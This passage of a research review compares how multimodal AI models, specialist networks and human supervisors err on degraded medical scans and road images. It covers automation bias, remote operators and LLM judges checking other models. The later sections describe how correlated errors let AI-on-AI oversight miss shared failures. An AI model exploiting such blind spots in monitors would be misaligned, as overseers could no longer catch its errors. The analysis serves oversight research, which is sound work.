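Direct comparisons of multimodal models and conventional medical networks on the same corrupted scans are hard to find. *Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 medical multimodal models with 23 conventional networks on clean breast ultrasound images, CT scans for COVID-19 and children's chest X-rays. Even when tuned for each dataset, the multimodal models generally fell short of the conventional networks' average performance.

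Zhu and colleagues also looked for where the multimodal models went wrong by training small classifiers, called probes, on the signals inside each model to see how much information about the diagnosis was present at each stage. The model's written answers rarely matched the accuracy of the probe on its last layer, and were sometimes less accurate. A model can therefore hold information that distinguishes the diagnoses and still give the wrong one. Running the same probes on degraded scans would show whether blur destroys that information or the model fails to use what is left.

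Combining separate studies doesn't fill the gap. For example, GPT-4o and the specialist network described earlier, which lost almost no accuracy under noise and blur, were tested on different retinal scans, with different answer choices and different severities of degradation, and the network had been trained for exactly this task. Comparing their results therefore can't show which system loses more accuracy from a given amount of blur, or whether both fail on the same patients.

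A classifier that leads on clean scans might lose its lead on degraded ones, because a multimodal model trained on web pictures may have seen more blurred images in training. BiomedCLIP, the closest model to a classifier in the study by Cheng and colleagues, lost its lead on X-rays when they added weak noise. But it learned from captions rather than labelled X-rays, so a conventional network might have done better.

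A first test would need few resources. Cheng and colleagues have published their degraded images, and many of their chest X-rays come from the same children's hospital in Guangzhou as those used by Zhu and colleagues. Researchers could run conventional networks on the degraded images, as long as the networks had not been trained on the originals.

### Two radiologists and three models on 377 chest X-rays

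In at least one study, clinicians and multimodal models read the same imperfect scans. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) tested whether they could identify the tubes and lines visible on chest X-rays and judge whether these were in the right place. Many of the X-rays came from portable machines in intensive care, where patients are often badly positioned and the exposure varies.

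Two radiologists read 377 of these X-rays, selected to include more misplaced devices. Both were co-authors, but they saw neither the correct labels nor the models' answers. They worked from the same JPEG files as the models, on laptops, without zooming or adjusting the contrast. In normal practice they would have had better equipment and probably done better.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a viewer classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%.

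| Task | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube present | 97.0 | 97.0 | 66.9 | 83.9 | 72.0 |
| Feeding tube present | 95.5 | 95.2 | 57.9 | 64.0 | 69.0 |
| Central venous line present | 74.3 | 89.2 | 43.8 | 50.4 | 46.5 |
| Swan–Ganz (heart) catheter present | 91.5 | 96.7 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 50.6 |
| Breathing tube misplaced | 64.1 | 74.8 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 50.0 |
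| Feeding tube misplaced | 57.4 | 59.0 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Central venous line misplaced | 62.0 | 70.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 51.2 |

Both radiologists did better than every model on every task. The gap between the best model and the lower-scoring radiologist ranged from 7 points for judging the position of a feeding tube or central line to 38 points for spotting a Swan–Ganz catheter.

The gaps were smaller on those tasks because the radiologists scored not far above chance, while the models were still close to guessing. The two radiologists also agreed poorly about whether feeding tubes were misplaced, with a kappa of 0.29, which limits how accurate human readers can be on that task. The breathing-tube result rests on only ten misplaced tubes, so missing one lowers balanced accuracy by five points.

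One radiologist rated image quality as adequate for 257 X-rays (68%), and the other did so for 288 (76%). Güzel and colleagues do not split their main results by image quality. Their study shows a wide gap on the mix of good and mediocre images that hospitals produce, but it doesn't show whether that gap widens or narrows as quality falls.

Splitting the results by image quality would be useful but would not settle the question, because the poorest X-rays may come from the sickest patients, who tend to have more tubes. The models' accuracy was 9 to 13 points lower when an X-ray showed more than one device, so a drop on poor images could be due to the extra devices rather than the image quality. Degrading copies of the good X-rays and showing them to new readers would separate the two effects.

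When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same X-rays again with the same question, its answers about feeding tubes agreed with the earlier ones only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.20). Some of the answers that change after blurring would therefore have changed anyway, so researchers measuring sensitivity to corruption can ask about the clean image several times to estimate how many. GPT-4o also found anywhere from 32% to 80% of breathing tubes, depending on which of three versions of the prompt it was given.

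### Flagging scans that are too poor to read

If a scan is bad enough, the best response is to ask for another one. Cheng and colleagues tested for this with their strong artefacts, which make a scan unreadable. On average, the models pointed out poor quality in 19.4% of these MRI scans, 12.8% of the retinal scans and 11.5% of the X-rays.

The rates varied widely by model and artefact. The earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of brain scans with strong noise and 82.5% of those with strong motion, but none of those with strong rotation. GPT-4o flagged 23.0% of the scans with strong motion. Including rotation lowers the averages, but it is a debatable test because a radiologist could turn the scan the right way up.

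The prompt could suppress warnings almost entirely. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of noisy brain scans when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when it had to give a bare label such as "normal" or "diseased". A hospital might prefer bare labels because software can process them easily, but they leave little room for a warning.

The scoring also discourages caution, because it counts both refusals and complaints about image quality as wrong answers. Suppose a model sees 200 scans with weak artefacts, diagnoses 120 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines to diagnose the other 50. It scores 60%, although 80% of its diagnoses were right. If it had guessed on those 50, it would probably have scored about 72%.

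This may explain why MedGemma was the best model at flagging ungradable images among real retinal photographs, at 78.0%, but had the largest relative drop in accuracy, 41%, on photographs that were poor but still readable. If it flagged many of those as well, part of the drop would be excessive caution instead of misdiagnosis. Similarly, GPT-4o detected 80.9% of diseased X-rays with motion artefacts when asked for only a label, but 33.1% when asked to reason step by step. Cheng and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to more frequent refusals, which they acknowledge may be responsible behaviour.

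Güzel and colleagues instead left out any X-ray that one of the models failed to process, including those that Claude refused because they were medical files. Both methods obscure part of a model's performance. It would be more informative to report how many scans a model answered, how accurate those answers were, and how often it flagged good scans by mistake.

Inconsistent answers might be a sign of uncertainty even when a model doesn't flag a poor scan. Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times and used agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. As images got worse, accuracy fell without a matching drop in confidence, so the models became more overconfident. Agreement is an imperfect measure, because a model can repeat the same answer with hedged wording. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* also reports that four medical models gave confident wrong answers on corrupted images,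 and proposes a separate layer that decides when a model should not answer.

Hospitals could instead ask a model to rate a scan's quality before requesting a diagnosis. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) had 16 open models score the quality of medical images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the scores by 20.6% on average, and changes in brightness by only 0.8%.

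Pixelation lowered the models' ratings, which the researchers describe as reduced performance, but a lower rating is the right response to a worse image. Ratings that did not fall are more worrying, and some models scored corrupted mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones. No clinicians rated the same images, so we can't tell how far the scores should have dropped.

The wording of the prompt also changed the ratings of clean images. Saying that an image came from a world-class institution raised the average score by 17.2%, and saying that it came from an old device lowered it by 14.7%, nearly three-quarters of the effect of pixelating it. Old equipment may well produce worse images on average, but these images were the same in every version of the test. Ouaari and colleagues' results suggest leaving such details out of the prompt, so that a clear scan from a small clinic is not rated lower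 than an equally clear one from a famous hospital.

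## What shared and machine-specific failures mean for human oversight

Hospitals and car companies often defend imperfect vision systems by saying that a person checks them. This check works only if the person can see what the system missed, judges the image independently, has time to act and can tell when to intervene. All of these conditions are less likely to hold on degraded images, because people and models both make more mistakes, some of those mistakes coincide, and wrong answers are harder to refute.

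### How often an error gets past both

Suppose a driver and a model answer the same yes-or-no question about a set of road images, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead. Each scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The product of their scores on an image is 1 only when both are wrong, so the average product across all the images is the share that both get wrong.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation (ρ) times the two standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability e has a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)). If the error rates are e₁ and e₂, then:

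share both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

When the two error rates are the same, ρ equals error consistency. The table gives hypothetical results for clear and foggy images.

| Each viewer's error rate | Both wrong if ρ = 0 | Both wrong if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (clear) | 1% | 4.6% |
| 30% (foggy) | 9% | 17.4% |

If the model's and the driver's errors are independent on clear roads but correlated in fog, the share of cases that both get wrong rises from 1% on clear roads to 17.4% in fog. Higher error rates account for about half of the increase, and the correlation accounts for the rest. The driver can correct 90% of the model's errors on clear roads but only 42% in fog.

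Even an error rate of 17.4% is a best case. The driver and the model disagree on another 25% of the foggy images, and someone would have to settle every one of those disagreements correctly to reach it. If the driver always trusts their own judgement, the final error rate is 30%, the same as with no model. Errors are slightly easier to catch on questions with more than two possible answers, because two viewers who are wrong in different ways still disagree, which can prompt a closer look.

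### Combining people and networks on noisy images

People can often see what a network has missed. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used 1,200 photographs of everyday objects to measure how useful this is. They degraded each photograph at four levels of phase noise, which misaligns the waves that make up a picture. The 145 participants each sorted 200 pictures into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same 4,800 degraded pictures.

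On some pictures, all six people who answered were right and confident while at most one of the five networks was right. On others, at least four networks were right and at most one person was. Steyvers and colleagues used a statistical model to combine answers from two people, two networks, or one of each. At the lightest noise level, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These are correlations in underlying confidence in each category, not in errors, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula above.

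A person and a network often did better together than two people or two networks, because the mixed pair's judgements were more independent. This could happen even when the network was less accurate than the person, but only if their accuracies were fairly close. AlexNet, an early classifier, was sometimes too inaccurate to help.

The benefit also depended on knowing how sure each viewer was. The table gives the accuracy of the combined answers, averaged over the five networks.

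| Information used to combine the answers | Lightest noise | Heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Answers and the person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Answers and the network's confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Both confidences and each viewer's typical errors | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The extra information added under 4 points at the lightest noise level and about 11 at the heaviest. But the statistical model had learned how much weight to give each viewer from labelled pictures with the same kind of noise. A driver entering fog has no such examples, and some of the driving models that Mammen and colleagues tested stayed just as confident under glare even as their accuracy fell. No participant saw a network's answer, so the experiment shows what an ideal way of combining human and network judgments could achieve, which is probably more than a human supervisor would.

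*Complementarity* usually has a stricter meaning for supervisors. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* defines it as a person with AI doing better than either does alone. Beating the unaided person is not enough, because a person could do that by copying a more accurate system.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI whose quality they don't know. For numerical predictions, they proved that a guaranteed gain is possible only if

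γ < δ × (variance of the person's errors ÷ total variance of the person's estimates)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. Negatively correlated errors satisfy the condition easily. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, for the condition to hold. Degraded images make the person worse, which helps satisfy the condition, but they probably also reduce δ and increase γ.

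Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in forecasting and social science tests. Telling a model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. The tests did not include images.

### When wrong advice changes the reading

The joint-error formula describes two viewers who answer separately. In practice, the person often sees the system's answer first. They may then accept it against their own judgement or stop examining the image, which researchers call automation bias.

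*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias in ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (ten of the 14) without AI and 39% with it.

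The readers could therefore see most of what the system missed, but many no longer reported it when the system left it unmarked. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations on these cases, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists with AI spent longer looking at the areas it flagged and less time on the rest of the breast, where any cancer the AI missed would be.

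On 14 mammograms where the system raised a false alarm, readers working alone were right 21% of the time, so most of these were shared failures. With AI, they were right 39% of the time. The system's marks came with suspicion scores, and low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have raised an alarm themselves. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so some of the improvement could also come from seeing them twice.

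In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found larger effects with a simulated AI. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
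|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading came with a suggestion, so part of each gap reflects the help radiologists got from correct suggestions. The study by Taib and colleagues gives a better estimate of the harm because it includes unaided readings of the same cases. Experience helped in the simulated test, and in one small study it seemed to protect readers fully. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but did not change the share for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from 30 readings.

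*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a person.

None of these researchers degraded the images, so the effect of blur or noise on automation bias is unknown. Degradation probably makes the bias worse because, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

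### Catching errors and anticipating them

Shared failures are hard for people to catch but relatively easy to anticipate. A driver who can barely see through the rain has good reason to doubt the camera too. Machine-specific failures are harder to anticipate. The driver could correct them, but has no obvious reason to check because the image looks clear enough.

Suppose a driver and two models each make 20 errors on 100 foggy images. Model A shares 15 of its errors with the driver, and model B shares four, the number expected by chance. The driver finds 30 of the images hard, including all 20 they get wrong. Each model's remaining errors are spread evenly across the images the driver gets right.

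| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shared with the driver | 15 | 4 |
| Errors the driver could correct by checking every image | 5 | 16 |
| Errors on images that the driver finds hard | About 16 | 6 |

A driver using model A should slow down whenever the road is hard to see, since about 16 of the model's 20 errors happen then. Slowing down then would guard against only six of model B's errors, so the driver would also have to keep checking when everything looked fine, and people are bad at sustaining that kind of attention. The better model for a given job therefore depends on whether the supervisor can check everything or can only be cautious when conditions look bad.

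The example assumes that people know when they are struggling, which is only partly true. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people's accuracy varied with their stated confidence, but some of their confident answers would still have been wrong.

Fluent answers can hide both kinds of failure. If the image is too poor for the person to judge, a detailed description looks like evidence, and they can't contradict it. If the image is readable, the description may draw attention away from what it omits. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* found that reviewers rated 88.4% of the reports from one model, MedVersa, as clearly written, compared with 78.1% of radiologists' reports. But 12.3% of MedVersa's reports contained hallucinations (invented content), against 0.1% of the radiologists'. Reports from another model, AIRead, were also rated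 as clearly written more often than the radiologists', but only 0.3% contained hallucinations. A reader could not have told from the clarity of the writing which model hallucinated more.

It is less certain whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no direct test. In a related study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans and short descriptions, either without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

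When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a brief answer followed it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the wrong diagnosis 30% of the time and were 12.2 points more accurate overall than radiologists without help. Those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

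Longer explanations are therefore not always more misleading, and reasoning that readers can check against the scan may help them. The evidence on wrong answers is limited, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. The scans were also ordinary, and if blur hid the features the reasoning described, readers would have less to check it against.

### A radiologist, a driver and a remote operator

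The value of a human check also depends on what the person can see and how long they have.

| | Radiologist | Driver | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | The scan that the model used | The road itself | The car's camera feed |
| Degradation shared with the system | Everything in the scan | Fog, rain and darkness, but not dirt on the camera | Everything in the feed, plus compression and delay |
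| Time | Usually enough to look again | Seconds | Enough only if the car can wait safely |
| Response when unsure | Request another image | Slow down | Keep the car stopped |

Radiologists and the model work from the same scan, with all of its defects. Radiologists have more time than drivers, but their time is also limited. Median reading time in a study by Taib and colleagues rose from 25 seconds with no AI marks to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A system that flags more regions to avoid missing cancers would therefore use up more of the time readers have to check it.

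Drivers have the view most independent of the camera. Water on the lens doesn't affect their view through the windscreen, so failures caused by a dirty lens are mostly machine-specific and a driver could catch them. Fog and darkness affect both the driver and the camera, and people in DriveBench misjudged about two in five corrupted scenes even without time pressure.

Tesla's safety statistics use a five-second window for crashes that follow a disengagement of its driver-assistance system. A car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. Senator Markey's office contrasts this with the 30-second window in federal reporting rules. The choice of window affects how many crashes after a disengagement count against the system, but neither window measures how long drivers need to recover control.

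Remote operators have the least independent view, because anything that degrades the camera feed also degrades theirs. They are also scarce. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis in March 2026, or one for every 43 cars. This may be enough when cars need help at different times, but bad weather affects a whole city at once. If 5% of the cars needed help in the same minute, 70 agents would have 150 requests to handle.

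According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, none of the seven companies the senator questioned disclosed how often its operators step in, and each sets its own limit for when a network delay is unsafe. Keeping a car stopped can also be unsafe. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles.

A remote check can also turn a right decision into a wrong one. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Bad weather can't explain the mistake, because the day was clear, according to the US accident investigators' preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped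 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). The agent was not deferring to the car, which had already stopped. The investigators have not yet explained the wrong answer.

Similar incidents continued after Waymo updated its software in November 2025. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported.

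Remote assistance is meant for cases like that one, where the car has time to wait for an answer. In another incident, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a pupil, who reported minor injuries. All the remote agent's actions that the NTSB describes, such as calling the emergency services, came after the collision. A remote operator can help decide what a stopped car should do next, but is unlikely to protect a pedestrian whom a moving car has failed to detect.

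### Models that check other models

Since people are slow and expensive, developers often use one model to check another. This works poorly if the two make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two written answers is better. They created ten judges from five open models, each with two styles of prompt, and compared their errors on 1,133 pairs. The average correlation between errors was 0.206. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

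n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The joint-error formula gives a similar ratio. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of the pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

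Earlier studies also found that errors become more alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this trend and a higher correlation between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) warns that the trend could lead to correlated failures in AI oversight. Using a model from a different company may not help much, since Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between strong models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

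Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But because the weaker judges were often wrong, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

These results come from text, but there is similar evidence from images. The networks tested by Steyvers and colleagues were much more like one another than like people, and the skin-cancer networks tested by Cino and colleagues shared far more errors than chance would produce. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if two models give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to alert anyone.

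### What the remedies cost

The simplest proposal is for people to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends this to radiologists to guard against anchoring on the AI's answer. Pesapane's own experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, suggests that the protection is weak. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own reading, and changed a correct reading to match it in 33.9% of cases when they saw it afterwards.

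Adding heatmaps of the regions that influenced the AI halved both rates, to about 17%. But the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Heatmaps are also of limited use on a badly blurred scan, because the radiologist must be able to read the image.

An independent first reading is still useful because it leaves a record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often the AI changes a right answer to a wrong one. However, clinicians must then read every image in full, which loses much of the time that AI could save.

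Screening programmes can go further and keep the two readings separate. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes the option of using AI as an independent reader in place of one of two radiologists. The joint-error formula then applies directly. A third reader has to settle the disagreements, which would occur on 18% of clear images and 25% of degraded ones at the hypothetical error rates above. Drivers can't use this approach because they have no time for a third opinion.

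A second sensor addresses the cause of many shared failures, because fog or darkness that degrades a camera image may have little effect on radar. If a radar unit missed 20% of pedestrians, independently of both the camera system and the driver, adding it would cut the share of foggy images in which the pedestrian goes undetected from 17.4% to about 3.5%. This estimate is optimistic because small or partly hidden pedestrians are hard for any sensor to detect. Radar also can't show whether a school bus has its lights flashing, and it raises the price of the car and the number of false alarms. The clinical equivalent is another view or another type of scan, which takes time and sometimes exposes the patient to more radiation.

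Checking a multimodal model with a specialist network costs less because the network can use the existing image. On PeSOTIF, the better type of system depended on the kind of scene, so their errors may differ. Suppose each makes 30 errors on 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors correlate at 0.1, the specialist network exposes about 19 of the model's errors, but at 0.7, about as high as between some pairs of image classifiers, it exposes only six. Because the two are equally accurate, the network also raises one false alarm for every error it exposes.

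Models with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of model built for making decisions. That was a text task, so developers of vision systems need to measure how often their models make the same errors on labelled images from their own cameras or scanners, in the conditions that worry them. A checker also needs access to the image. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* acknowledges that its checker, which read only the report text, could not detect errors that require looking at the scan.

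Image-quality gates reject poor images before anyone interprets them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are degraded, and the model and the person both misread 17.4% of the degraded images and 1% of the clear ones. They would make about 26 joint errors, two-thirds of them on degraded images. A gate that rejected 80% of the degraded images and 5% of the clear ones would leave about 12 joint errors among the accepted images, but it would send back 125 images.

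A less accurate gate could reject too many good images to be practical. The blur detector that Cino and colleagues tried would have discarded 37% of good images to catch most of the poor ones, which here would mean sending back more than 400 images. Asking the model to abstain avoids a separate gate, but most of the models Cheng and colleagues tested rarely flagged unreadable scans.

Quality gates suit clinics best because the operator can often take a better image while the patient is still there. The review of thyroid diagnosis describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With five patients, each error changes accuracy by 20 points, but the range still suggests that some of the AI's failures were avoidable.

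A moving car can't wait for a better image of the road. If its gate hands control to the driver in fog, the driver must take over when they also see badly and have the least time to react. A car with such a gate should slow down before handing over control, although this lengthens the journey and may surprise drivers behind. Gates also catch few machine-specific failures on images that look good, so they can't replace the other checks.
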